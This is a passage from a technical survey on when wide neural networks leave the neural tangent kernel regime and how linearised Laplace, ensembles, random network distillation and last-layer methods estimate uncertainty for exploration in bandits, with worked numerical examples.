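### What pushes a network out of the kernel regime

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, point out that whether a very wide network stays in the kernel regime depends on the relationship between width, learning rate and the scale of the initial weights.

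Smaller initial weights make the network more sensitive to weight movement. Training is lazy when Chizat and colleagues' ratio $\kappa=\Delta\,\|H\|/\|g\|^2$ is small. Multiplying all the initial weights of an $L$-layer ReLU network by $s$ multiplies the squared gradient $\|g\|^2$ by $s^{2L-2}$ and the curvature $\|H\|$ by $s^{L-2}$, so it multiplies $\kappa$ by $s^{-L}$. Halving the initial weights therefore makes $\kappa$ 4 times larger in a two-layer network and 32 times larger in a five-layer one.

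Depth also makes the kernel less predictable at initialisation. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarises earlier work which found that the kernel's variance becomes much larger than its mean when depth is large relative to width. Two initialisations of the same network can then give quite different features, and hence different bonuses.

More data can also move the weights further, because each new example adds an error to correct and the ridge penalty's limit on their distance from initialisation grows like $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. So a network that is nearly linear in its weights after 100 rounds may not be after 10,000.

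The argument that the weights stay in the ball assumes that they move almost continuously, so it fails for large steps. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) analyse one gradient step on the hidden weights of a two-layer network, with a step size that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$. Up to small fluctuations, the step adds a multiple of the same vector to every hidden neuron's weights. That vector is the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its outcome. If the outcome depends on the input only through $x\cdot a$ for some fixed direction $a$, the vector points roughly along $a$, and the neurons start to respond to that direction.

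Some parametrisations are built so that training moves the weights far from initialisation at any width. In the mean-field scaling, the output carries a factor $1/m$ and the learning rate is $m$ times larger to compensate, so each hidden weight moves by an amount that does not shrink as $m$ grows. Yang and Hu generalised this idea to deeper networks in 2021 as $\mu$P. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, Yang and Hu also compared word representations from the two kinds of infinitely wide network, and found that those from the kernel regime scored close to zero on word analogies while those from $\mu$P did significantly better.

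*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) finds the same divide in a simplified model. Depending on the values of two scaling exponents, the change in the kernel during training either vanishes as the dimension grows or stays of order 1.

### Measuring how far the features move

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are close enough to linear to satisfy a known theorem. The theorem concerns natural gradient descent, an optimiser that uses curvature information, and guarantees fast convergence under two conditions. The kernel matrix at $\theta_0$ must be invertible, and the matrix of gradients must be stable. Write $G_\theta$ for the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the training inputs at weights $\theta$, and $\mu_{\min}$ for the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at $\theta_0$. Stability requires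 some $C\le1/2$ with

$$\|G_\theta-G_{\theta_0}\|\le\frac C3\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\frac{3\,\|r-f_0\|}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}}.$$

A linear model has $C=0$. At $C=1/2$ the gradients may change by a sixth of $\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}$, the matrix's smallest singular value.

Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at the maximum distance and computed the value of $C$ each draw would need. A single draw with a value above 1/2 is enough to violate the condition.

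- **Shallow ReLU network.** On a regression problem with 16 examples and two-dimensional inputs, the kernel matrix became well conditioned at a width of about 500. The stability measure stayed above 1/2 at every width up to $10^7$.
- **Deeper ReLU networks.** With three and five layers on the same data, the measure dropped sharply around width 500 but stayed well above 1/2. More depth made it worse.
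- **WideResNet.** For a ten-layer convolutional network on 400 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, the measure was many orders of magnitude above 1/2 at every width they could afford. Training sets with more images raised it further.

All of these networks used the NTK convention, for which the kernel theory was designed. In the shallow network, the gradient change shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$, and at that rate halving $C$ requires 64 times the width.

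However, the choice of inputs makes this a harsh test. The 16 inputs come from the unit square and are rescaled to length 1, so they all lie on a quarter circle. The closest two are typically about a third of a degree apart, which makes $\mu_{\min}$ tiny. This enlarges the region in which the gradients must be stable and reduces the change the condition allows. The test also uses random weights rather than trained ones, and training usually moves the weights in directions that change the gradients less. The result therefore rules out applying this theorem to these networks, but it does not measure how wrong their error bars are.

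A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence on trained networks. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and measured $\|\theta-\theta_0\|/\|\theta_0\|$ at the end. For a two-layer network on rotated images of digits, this ratio approached zero as the width grew, as the kernel theory predicts. For WideResNets trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) per task, it stayed large even at widths beyond those in common use.

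After only five epochs per task, the WideResNets looked more like kernel models, in that wider networks forgot less of the earlier tasks. But with so little training, the networks had also learned less in the first place, so this result could easily be mistaken for evidence that width produces kernel behaviour.

### One direction or 210

One of the reward functions in the simulations of Zhou and colleagues is $h(x)=10(x\cdot a)^2$, where $x$ has 20 entries and $a$ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. This reward is linear in the $20\times21/2=210$ distinct products $x_ix_j$, so a learner that uses these products as fixed features has 210 directions to explore. A network that has learned $a$ needs only the single feature $(x\cdot a)^2$.

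Suppose both learners have seen 1,000 options spread evenly over the unit sphere, with $\lambda=1$, noise of standard deviation 1, $S=10$ and $\delta=0.05$. The ridge formulas then give:

| | 210 products | Single feature $(x\cdot a)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | 362 | 2.1 |
| Confidence radius | 29.2 | 12.8 |
| Bonus for an option with $(x\cdot a)^2=1/20$ | 12.1 | 0.23 |
| Bonus for the best option, $x=a$ | 12.1 | 4.6 |

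An average option has $(x\cdot a)^2=1/20$ and an expected reward of 0.5. The fixed features give it a bonus larger than the whole range of rewards, 0 to 10. The learner with the single feature has already learned that the option is poor, and its remaining uncertainty is about options near $a$.

This comparison flatters the network, because it assumes that the network has found $a$. Finding it is harder for this reward than for most. Consider a ReLU neuron with weight vector $w$ of length 1 and overlap $c=w\cdot a$, in a network whose starting output is zero. With evenly spread inputs, the average first gradient moves $w$ along

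$$\pm\big[(1-c^2)\,w+2c\,a\big],$$

where the sign is that of the neuron's output weight. The pull towards $a$ is proportional to the overlap that the neuron happens to have already, typically about 0.22 in 20 dimensions. The theorem of Lobo and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires the reward to have a non-zero average slope along $a$, and the slope of a square averages to zero.

Learned features have a well-established advantage for rewards that do have such a slope. Lobo and colleagues cite results showing that a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn a typical function of $x\cdot a$, whereas kernel methods with fixed features cannot learn such functions to arbitrary precision from any finite amount of data as the dimension grows.

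Fixed features overestimate uncertainty when the reward depends on far fewer directions than the features distinguish, as in the table. This error is safe but inefficient, since the learner keeps testing differences that do not affect the reward.

Fixed features understate uncertainty when the reward lies outside what they can represent with the assumed norm $S$. Another reward function in Zhou and colleagues' simulations is $\cos(3\,x\cdot a)$, which is not a combination of the 210 products. After a million evenly spread observations, ridge regression on the products predicts about $-2.7$ at $x=a$, where the true reward is $-0.99$. With $S=5.1$, enough for the best quadratic fit, the bonus is 0.68, so the interval excludes the truth. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A richer kernel can represent the cosine, but only if the user sets $S$ high enough.

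Learned features can also give too little uncertainty. Suppose the network represents the quadratic reward as $10(\hat a\cdot x)^2$, where its learned direction $\hat a$ is 20 degrees away from $a$. For an option at right angles to $\hat a$, in the plane that contains both directions, the network predicts 0, while the true reward is $10\sin^2 20^\circ\approx1.17$. The gradient with respect to the learned direction, $20(\hat a\cdot x)\,x$, is also zero for this option, so the bonus is zero even though the features include the gradient with respect to every weight. Turning $\hat a$ by a small angle changes the prediction in proportion to the square of that angle, which a first-order method misses.

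### Effective dimension after training

Several 2026 papers measure how training reshapes the features. In the setting of Lobo and colleagues, the kernel of the hidden activations after one large step is close to

$$k_1(x,x')=k_0\big(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\;\Gamma^{1/2}x'\big),\qquad \Gamma=A\,I+B\,aa^\top,$$

where $k_0$ is the kernel before the step. The network behaves as if someone had stretched the inputs along $a$ and then applied the old kernel. The stretch $B$ grows like $\eta^2/d$ with the step size $\eta$, so larger steps favour the relevant direction more strongly. A summary of earlier research in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same tendency over longer training, with gradient features concentrating along directions relevant to the task.

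This concentration should reduce the effective dimension, and Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, measured by how much. They use a slightly different count from $\tilde d$. If $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the average of $gg^\top$ over the training inputs, the count at scale $\tau$ is

$$\sum_j\Big(\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\tau}\Big)^2 .$$

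A direction counts almost fully if its eigenvalue is far above $\tau$ and hardly at all if it is far below.

A two-layer ReLU network with 51,712 weights was trained on 4,096 examples. The inputs had 100 entries but lay on a four-dimensional surface. At $\tau=0.01$, the median count over ten runs fell from 12.6 at initialisation to 3.52 after training. In another experiment, with inputs in up to 100 clusters, the count was also lower after training than at initialisation.

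The figure of 3.52 depends heavily on the scale $\tau$. An average over $n$ inputs at scale $\tau$ corresponds to a design matrix with $\lambda=n\tau$, so $\tau=0.01$ means $\lambda\approx41$. At $\tau=0.000316$, or $\lambda\approx1.3$, the trained network's count was 36.7. Since $\log(1+z)$ is at least $(z/(1+z))^2$, the log-determinant for these inputs is also at least 36.7, which makes $\tilde d$ at least 4.6. Training compresses the features, but $\tilde d$ remains above the roughly 2.4 needed for an informative regret bound over 5,000 rounds with two options.

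Kharel and colleagues' guarantee bounds the average gap between the training error and the error on fresh noisy outcomes at the same inputs, whereas a bandit learner needs an error bar for an option it has not tried, after choosing its own data. Their count for non-linear models includes a correction for the network's curvature at the trained weights, so, like methods that linearise the trained network, it does not rely on $\theta_0$.

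Compression also appears in the hidden activations. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the effective rank of the activations' inner-product matrices during training, in fully connected networks on handwritten digits and in residual networks on CIFAR-10. The rank fell sharply, to as little as 1/300 of its original value in the largest fully connected network, and larger networks compressed faster. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports that training on superconductor data compresses the gradient features along directions related to superconductivity.

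A smaller effective dimension helps a learner only if the directions that training dropped don't affect the reward. Training compresses the features using rewards from only the options the learner chose, so it can remove a rarely tried direction before the learner has tested whether it matters. The exploration bonus for options in that direction then shrinks too.

### Features that settle

The linear approach can arguably still work when the features move far from their initial values, as long as they then stop changing. A learner could explore at random, train the network, freeze the trained gradients as features, and build a new design matrix from later rounds only. The frozen features would not depend on the noise in those rounds, so the ridge theorem would apply again if the reward is linear in the frozen features. Xu and colleagues' two-phase method for small ReLU networks follows a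 similar plan.

The evidence that features settle early is weak. The activation ranks in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* fell sharply only after a short initial phase, so a learner that froze its features during that phase would have missed most of the compression. Activation rank is also an indirect measure, since the kernel can keep changing while the rank stays the same. NeuralUCB restarts from $\theta_0$ whenever it retrains, so its design matrix depends both on whether features settle within each run and on whether successive runs end with similar features.

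Most proofs for neural bandits still assume that the weights stay close to initialisation. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) explores only in the last layer of a deep network, but its analysis still bounds the distance from the initial weights so that the kernel regime holds. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues left analysis beyond that regime to future work.

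### Feature learning inside the kernel regime

St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the kernel regime on different grounds, and argue that the contrast with feature learning is too simple. Each hidden activation may barely change, but, as with the weights, the total change across a wide layer does not vanish. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a text dataset and compared the last hidden layer before and after:

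| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in one activation | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations changes during training, even in the infinite-width limit. They argue that this answers part of Yang and Hu's comparison, because the word experiment used a single hidden layer with no non-linearity, where different words start with unrelated random representations. With a second layer and ReLU, different words can have related representations from the start.

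The table supports the claim about the total change. It fits less well with the claim that individual activations barely change, because the largest single change grew with width, whereas under the theory it should shrink.

In this regime, the change in the inner product is too small to affect the error bars of a wide network. The inner product is a sum over $m$ neurons and is of order $m$, while the change is of order 1. The kernel divides the sum by $m$, so the change disappears from the kernel as the network widens. The ridge formulas depend only on the kernel, so they give the same bonuses whether or not one calls this feature learning. In the example with 210 directions, the network would still have to explore all of them.

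Predictive performance is a better argument for the kernel regime. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite an extensive comparison from 2020 in which kernel models often beat finite networks, although ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels. When the initial kernel already suits the task, changing the features helps less, so leaving those changes out of the linear error bars does less harm. Lavie and colleagues likewise expect feature learning to save the most data when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the target. A few initial observations are not enough to determine reliably whether the kernel suits the task.

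## Linearising at the trained weights, and other sources of variance

If training changes the gradient features, the natural repair is to build the linear model where training ended. Let $\theta_{\rm tr}$ be the trained weights and $\tilde g(x)=g(x;\theta_{\rm tr})$ the gradient there. The expansion becomes

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_{\rm tr})+\tilde g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_{\rm tr}).$$

A linearisation around the trained weights is exact at those weights, however far they have moved from $\theta_0$. The linearised Laplace approximation is the usual way to get error bars from it.

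### A Gaussian over the weights

Suppose the rewards have Gaussian noise with variance $\nu^2$, and each weight has a Gaussian prior around its initial value with variance $\nu^2/\lambda$. The penalised training loss divided by $\nu^2$ is then the negative log posterior density, up to a constant, so the weights that minimise the loss are the most probable ones. Many implementations centre the prior on zero instead, which corresponds to ordinary weight decay and gives the same variance formulas.

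The exact posterior of a network has no closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, derive it from a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss. The slope is zero at the minimum, and for squared error the curvature is

$$\frac1{\nu^2}\Big[\lambda I+\sum_i\tilde g(x_i)\tilde g(x_i)^\top+\sum_i\big(f(x_i;\theta_{\rm tr})-r_i\big)H(x_i;\theta_{\rm tr})\Big].$$

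The Gauss–Newton approximation drops the last sum, which is small if the network fits well or is nearly linear. What remains is $\tilde Z/\nu^2$, where $\tilde Z$ is the design matrix built from the trained gradients. The weights then have the distribution $\mathcal N(\theta_{\rm tr},\nu^2\tilde Z^{-1})$, and the linear expansion gives the variance of the prediction in closed form:

$$\nu^2\,\tilde g(x)^\top\tilde Z^{-1}\tilde g(x)=\frac{\nu^2}\lambda\Big(\tilde k(x,x)-\tilde k_x^\top(\tilde K+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde k_x\Big).$$

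The right-hand side again has the Gaussian-process interpretation of ridge regression, now with the kernel $\tilde k(x,x')=\tilde g(x)^\top\tilde g(x')$. The linearised Laplace approximation is therefore a Gaussian process with the empirical NTK at the trained weights, as Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*.

The one-weight model $f(x;\theta)=\theta^2x$ from the previous section starts at 0.1 and is trained on 50 rewards of 1 at $x=1$ with $\lambda=1$. At the trained weight, the bracket is 198.3 with the last sum and 199.2 without it, so dropping the sum changes little. At the untrained weight, the errors are large and the bracket is $-96$, which cannot be the curvature of a Gaussian because it is negative. Gauss–Newton gives 3 there. Weber and colleagues note that the Gauss–Newton version stays valid at any weights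 as long as the penalty is strictly convex, which is useful because training rarely reaches an exact minimum.

Linearising the network's output matters as much as the Gaussian. Consider $f(x;\theta)=\theta_1\theta_2x$ with trained weights $(1,1)$, after 100 observations at $x=1$ with $\nu=1/2$. The data determine the prediction at $x=1$ to within about 0.05. They don't constrain the direction $(1,-1)$, because moving along it leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the Gaussian keeps its prior width there. Moving one standard deviation in this direction gives the weights $(1.35,0.65)$, where the linear model still predicts 1 but the actual network predicts 0.875. A network with a million weights has many such directions, and a draw from the Gaussian moves the weights along all of them at once.

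Weber and colleagues compared the two options on a small tanh network fitted to noisy samples of a sine curve. They measured negative log-likelihood, which penalises wrong predictions and error bars of the wrong size, so lower is better. With the full curvature matrix and both scales tuned, the linearised version scored 0.51, while running the actual network on sampled weights scored 3.44.

### Letting the data set the scale

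The ridge bonus needs the user to supply $\nu$ and $S$. The Laplace approximation offers a way to choose $\nu$ and $\lambda$ from the data, by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that the model gives to the observed rewards, averaged over all weights in the prior. For $n$ rewards, its logarithm is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{2\nu^2}\Big(\sum_i\big(f(x_i;\theta_{\rm tr})-r_i\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta_{\rm tr}-\theta_0\|^2\Big)-\frac12\log\frac{\det\tilde Z}{\det\lambda I}-\frac n2\log(2\pi\nu^2).$$

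The bracket favours a close fit that moves the weights little. The log-determinant, which also appears in the confidence radius, penalises flexibility. At fixed $\lambda$, the best $\nu^2$ is the bracket divided by $n$.

Unlike the ridge bonus, these error bars depend on the rewards. Suppose a linear learner with $\lambda=1$ has seen the feature $(1,0)$ nine times. If every reward was 0.5, the best $\nu$ is 0.16. If five rewards were 0.9 and four were 0, the average is the same but the best $\nu$ is 0.47, about three times as large. The posterior standard deviation for the untried feature $(0,1)$ equals $\nu$, so it also triples.

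In the same example, if all nine rewards were 0, the best $\nu$ would be 0 and every error bar would vanish, including the one for the feature nobody has tried. An article with a 5% click rate gets no clicks from nine readers about 63% of the time. A learner that sets its scale this way therefore needs a floor on $\nu$, or it can stop exploring after a run of bad luck.

Weber and colleagues also compared marginal likelihood with tuning the scales directly for predictive likelihood. Direct tuning was better when they adjusted both the prior and the noise (0.51 against 0.90, with the linearised output and full curvature). When they searched over the prior scale alone, marginal likelihood was better (0.85 against 1.44). Marginal likelihood also takes less computation, since it needs a determinant but no matrix inverse or predictions. These results come from one toy problem, so they don't show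 which method is better in general.

### What the trained features gain and lose

Linearising at the trained weights lets the error bars reflect what the network has learned. In the quadratic reward example, the learner with the one relevant feature could dismiss an average option that the learner with 210 fixed products would still explore.

However, the ridge theorem no longer applies, because the rewards have shaped the features, as they do when gradients are recomputed. A confidence radius computed for the single feature $(x\cdot a)^2$ accounts for the error in its coefficient but not for the search over directions in 20 dimensions that found $a$. If the data are few and training has found a direction that happens to fit the noise, the error bars are as narrow as if that direction had been known in advance.

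The expansion also describes the network only near one solution. Suppose the network is $10(\hat a\cdot x)^2$ in two dimensions, and the learner has tried only $x=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $x=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, 50 times each, with a reward of 5 every time. Both $\hat a=(1,0)$ and $\hat a=(0,1)$ fit perfectly, but at $x=(0.6,0.8)$ they predict 3.6 and 6.4. A network that trained to $(1,0)$ has an unscaled bonus of only 0.12 at that point, because the training gradients determine both weights locally. The local curvature does not account for the other solution, whose prediction is 2.8 higher.

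Training several networks from different random weights would reveal it if some of them reached each solution. Such a deep ensemble is the standard alternative to Laplace methods, and researchers often use the disagreement among its members to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### The spread of trained networks is a different variance

In the kernel regime there is only one linear model, so ensemble members cannot end at distinct solutions of this kind. They still disagree, because they start from different outputs. A very wide network trained without a penalty ends at $f_0(x)+k_x^\top K^{-1}(r-f_0)$, where $f_0$ is its random starting output. Let $\kappa(x,x')$ be the covariance of the starting outputs over random initialisations, with $\kappa_x$ and $\mathcal K$ defined from $\kappa$ as $k_x$ and $K$ are from $k$. The covariance of the trained networks is then

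$$\Sigma_{\rm ens}(x,x')=\kappa(x,x')-k_x^\top K^{-1}\kappa_{x'}-\kappa_x^\top K^{-1}k_{x'}+k_x^\top K^{-1}\mathcal K K^{-1}k_{x'},$$

whereas the posterior covariance of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel is

$$\Sigma_{\rm post}(x,x')=k(x,x')-k_x^\top K^{-1}k_{x'}.$$

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the ensemble and posterior formulas in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. The formulas agree if $\kappa$ equals $k$, and they agree up to a constant factor if $\kappa$ is a multiple of $k$. Ordinary networks meet neither condition, because their $\kappa$ is only the last layer's contribution to the tangent kernel $k$. The earlier layers contribute the rest, so the ensemble variance is never larger than the posterior variance.

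For one hidden ReLU layer in the NTK convention, and a single training input of length 1, the two variances at another input of length 1 are:

| Angle between the inputs | Posterior variance | Ensemble variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.358 | 0.115 | 0.32 |
| 60° | 0.778 | 0.324 | 0.42 |
| 90° | 0.975 | 0.462 | 0.47 |

The ratio changes with the angle, so no single rescaling turns one into the other. The difference is larger with the two-copy construction in NeuralUCB, which sets every starting output to zero, so $\kappa=0$ and all very wide networks end at the same function. Their spread is zero even after a single observation, while the posterior variance is as large as before.

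Noise in the rewards adds another gap. With a penalty $\lambda$, $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $K^{-1}$ in both formulas. Even if $\kappa=k$, the posterior variance then exceeds the ensemble variance by

$$\lambda\,\big\|(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x\big\|^2 .$$

This equals the variance that reward noise of variance $\lambda$ causes in a ridge prediction. Members of an ensemble all train on the same noisy rewards, so their disagreement does not reflect how the rewards could have varied. With only one training input, $k=\kappa=1$ there and $\lambda=1$, the posterior variance at that input is 0.5, of which the ensemble captures 0.25. Adding fresh noise to each member's rewards, as Sun, Wang and Xu do in their bandit algorithm, supplies the missing variance.

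Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, separate the same two components, which they call procedural variability (from the random start) and data variability (from the sample). Averaging $M$ networks divides the procedural variance by $M$ but does not change the data variance. They remove the procedural part by training one extra network from the same initial weights and on the same inputs as the original, but with the average untrained output, usually zero, as the target. Subtracting its output from the original's gives the prediction of an infinite ensemble. Resampling the data then yields confidence intervals from as few as four trained networks. The guarantee assumes that every network is wide enough to behave like its linearisation.

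### Classification

When a network outputs class probabilities through a softmax layer, the kernel of those probabilities changes during training at any width, as Liu and colleagues showed. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, move the softmax into the loss and linearise the raw scores. This works only if the scores stay finite. With the usual cross-entropy loss and one certain label per example, a perfect fit needs infinite scores, and the weights keep moving away from $\theta_0$. Plenk and colleagues prove that this can be prevented either by penalising the distance from $\theta_0$ or by giving every class a positive target probability, as in label smoothing. Under either condition, the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors.

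They checked this on a four-layer network that separated odd from even handwritten digits. With hard labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it settled, but at some distance from its initial value. With a penalty of 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at fairly small widths.

For the uncertainty of the scores, they approximate the ensemble by a Gaussian and compare it with the Laplace posterior. Let $H_{\rm loss}$ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to the training scores at the solution, and let $A=KH_{\rm loss}+\lambda I$. If $\kappa=k$, the posterior covariance exceeds the approximate ensemble covariance by

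$$\lambda\,k_x^\top A^{-\top}H_{\rm loss}A^{-1}k_{x'},$$

which can never be a negative variance. For squared error $H_{\rm loss}$ is the identity matrix, and the expression becomes the noise term for regression. With the true $\kappa$, which is smaller than $k$, the ensemble is narrower still. The comparison shows which error bar is wider, and leaves open which one matches the actual error more closely.

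### Random network distillation

Practitioners use random network distillation for exploration as a substitute for an ensemble because it takes less compute to train. A predictor network is trained to match the output of a target network, whose random weights stay fixed, on the inputs seen so far. The predictor's squared error is small near familiar inputs and larger elsewhere, so it can serve as a novelty signal.

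Zanger and colleagues showed that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error is the ensemble variance. (One corollary in the paper omits the half, but its proof includes it.) The error is Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance is $\Sigma_{\rm ens}$ with $\kappa$ replaced by the covariance of the starting error, which is $2\kappa$ because the predictor and the target both start at random. If the two networks have $J$ outputs each, half the squared error averaged over outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $J+1$ independently trained networks.

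The signal has the same limits as an ensemble. It does not depend on the rewards, so it contains none of the variance from noise. To get the posterior, Zanger and colleagues change the target. They sum the predictor's initial gradients with respect to all weights below the last layer, each multiplied by a random number. This gives the target exactly the part of the NTK that $\kappa$ lacks, so the starting error has covariance $k$. After training, each output's error is an independent draw from the posterior, centred on zero. Adding a draw to an ordinary prediction gives a sample for Thompson sampling.

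Zanger and colleagues tested two-layer networks with 10 training points in three dimensions and 5,000 test points. The discrepancy between 512 separate networks and one distillation model with 512 outputs fell steadily as the width increased. The outputs share all their hidden layers, and their independence depends on the kernel regime. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens when the hidden layers learn features.

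### Value learning

In reinforcement learning, the network often predicts a value, the expected total of future rewards from a situation. Temporal-difference learning trains the network towards the observed reward plus $\rho$ times its own prediction for the next situation, where $\rho<1$ is a discount factor. The common semi-gradient version does not differentiate through that prediction.

In ordinary regression, changing the random start so that $\kappa=k$ makes the ensemble match the posterior. Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026), in *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, prove that the two cannot be made to match in semi-gradient learning. A likely reason is that each reward constrains the difference between two values, $f(x)-\rho f(x')$. A posterior would use the gradients at both $x$ and $x'$, while semi-gradient training moves the weights only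 along the gradient at $x$. Wu and colleagues instead derive an upper confidence bound for the value function directly and show that a neural network can estimate it.

The kernel analysis also requires more here than in regression. According to *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), convergence requires the matrix $K-\rho K'$ to be positive definite, where $K'$ holds the kernel values between next situations and current ones. This condition concerns temporal-difference learning itself, and making the network wider does not guarantee it. The analysis also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that many practical systems use to compute their targets.

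### Sampling from linearised networks

For a linear model, an ensemble can match the posterior without any special target. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to avoid large matrices. Their method takes a trained network, linearises it at $\theta_{\rm tr}$, and then repeats two steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight.
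2. From there, train the linear model on the original data by gradient descent.

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights along a combination of the training gradients. Any part of the noise at right angles to all of those gradients survives training. The resulting models fit the data equally well and differ only in directions the data do not constrain. With the earlier input $(1,1)$ and outcome 2, every run ends at $(1,1)$ plus a random multiple of $(1,-1)$, and the prediction at $(1,0)$ has variance $s^2/2$. In general, for squared error and linearly independent gradients, the variance is

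$$s^2\big(\tilde k(x,x)-\tilde k_x^\top\tilde K^{-1}\tilde k_x\big).$$

This is the noise-free posterior with the trained kernel, because perturbing every weight of a linear model gives starting outputs whose covariance is proportional to the model's kernel.

The variance is proportional to $s^2$, so Wilson and colleagues train once with a small $s$ and rescale afterwards, choosing the scale that gives the best calibration on held-out data. Their results on three standard regression datasets, as negative log-likelihood with computing time in seconds, were:

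| Dataset | Linearised sampling | Deep ensemble | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −2.40 (0.15 s) | −1.65 (102 s) | −2.48 (0.27 s) |
| Protein | 0.21 (1.4 s) | 0.20 (1,015 s) | 0.46 (9.5 s) |
| Power plant | −0.89 (0.17 s) | −1.01 (80 s) | 29.4 (32 s) |

The Laplace method used a factored approximation to the curvature matrix on the protein data. Linearised sampling was about as accurate as the ensemble and hundreds of times faster. The Laplace method failed badly on the power-plant data. Both linearised methods use gradients at the trained weights as features, so the failure probably comes from the scale or the numerics.

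The speed advantage is smaller for images once the time to train the original network is included. For handwritten digits, sampling took 106 seconds on top of 257 seconds for the original network, against 2,845 for the ensemble. The two methods were about equally good at distinguishing digits from other kinds of images, scoring 0.930 and 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On clothing images, sampling was better, at 0.904 against 0.876. With a larger residual network on CIFAR-10, sampling only roughly matched three scalable Laplace variants. The theorem also doesn't cover classification, since cross-entropy has no finite minimum when the model can fit the labels perfectly.

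The regression comparisons set the scale on held-out data and use test points from the same source as the training data. But a learner exploring options gets no held-out rewards for those it has avoided. The method also samples around one trained network, so, like the Laplace approximation, it would miss the second solution in the two-direction example.

### Why the last layer alone is too certain

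Last-layer methods such as NeuralLinear need the least computation, because their design matrix has only one row per last-layer weight, but they treat every earlier layer as known. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues stress that this understates epistemic uncertainty, because the earlier layers learned from the same limited data. The last layer contributes only part of the kernel $\tilde k$, and removing the rest can only reduce the posterior variance.

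For example, take the quadratic model $v(\hat a\cdot x)^2$ with a trained output weight $v=10$, 1,000 evenly spread past options in 20 dimensions, and $\lambda=1$. For an option at 45 degrees to $\hat a$, the last-layer bonus is 0.18 before scaling. Including the gradients with respect to $\hat a$ raises it to 0.38, because most of the uncertainty is about the direction $\hat a$, which the last-layer model treats as known.

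The correction that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues propose keeps the small matrix. Let $a(x)$ be the list of last-layer activations and $g_{\rm hid}(x)$ the trained gradient with respect to all earlier weights. They fit a matrix $A$ by least squares so that $g_{\rm hid}(x)\approx A\,a(x)$ on the training inputs. The full kernel is then approximately

$$a(x)^\top\big(I+A^\top A\big)\,a(x').$$

This amounts to a last-layer model with a larger prior variance, $I+A^\top A$ instead of $I$, so the predictive variance is never below that of the plain last-layer model. To save more time, they estimate $A$ and the design matrix from a random subset of the training points. The resulting error shrinks like one over the square root of the subset's size.

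A larger prior matters most where data are scarce. The quadratic example has 1,000 observations for a single last-layer feature, so the correction raises the bonus only from 0.18 to 0.19. The gradient with respect to $\hat a$ varies in 20 directions, which one activation cannot represent. A wide last layer should capture more, but the method still depends on how well the activations predict the gradients of the earlier layers.

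The correction helped consistently in their experiments, which used networks trained in the $\mu$P scaling, under which features move. It lowered the negative log-likelihood on each of five regression datasets, for instance from 3.39 to 3.10 on concrete strength, where an ensemble scored 3.15. They also tested it on the Wheel bandit, an artificial problem in which the best option pays well only in a small region of contexts. At the hardest setting, the last-layer model had 55.8% of the regret of random choice and the corrected one had 21.8%, or 22.3% with subsampling. A competing method that fits the last layer by variational inference, and so also ignores uncertainty in earlier layers, reached 24.4%. Much of the last-layer model's regret may therefore come from how its posterior was fitted and scaled, as well as from the missing gradients.

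## How the bonuses perform in experiments

### The original tests

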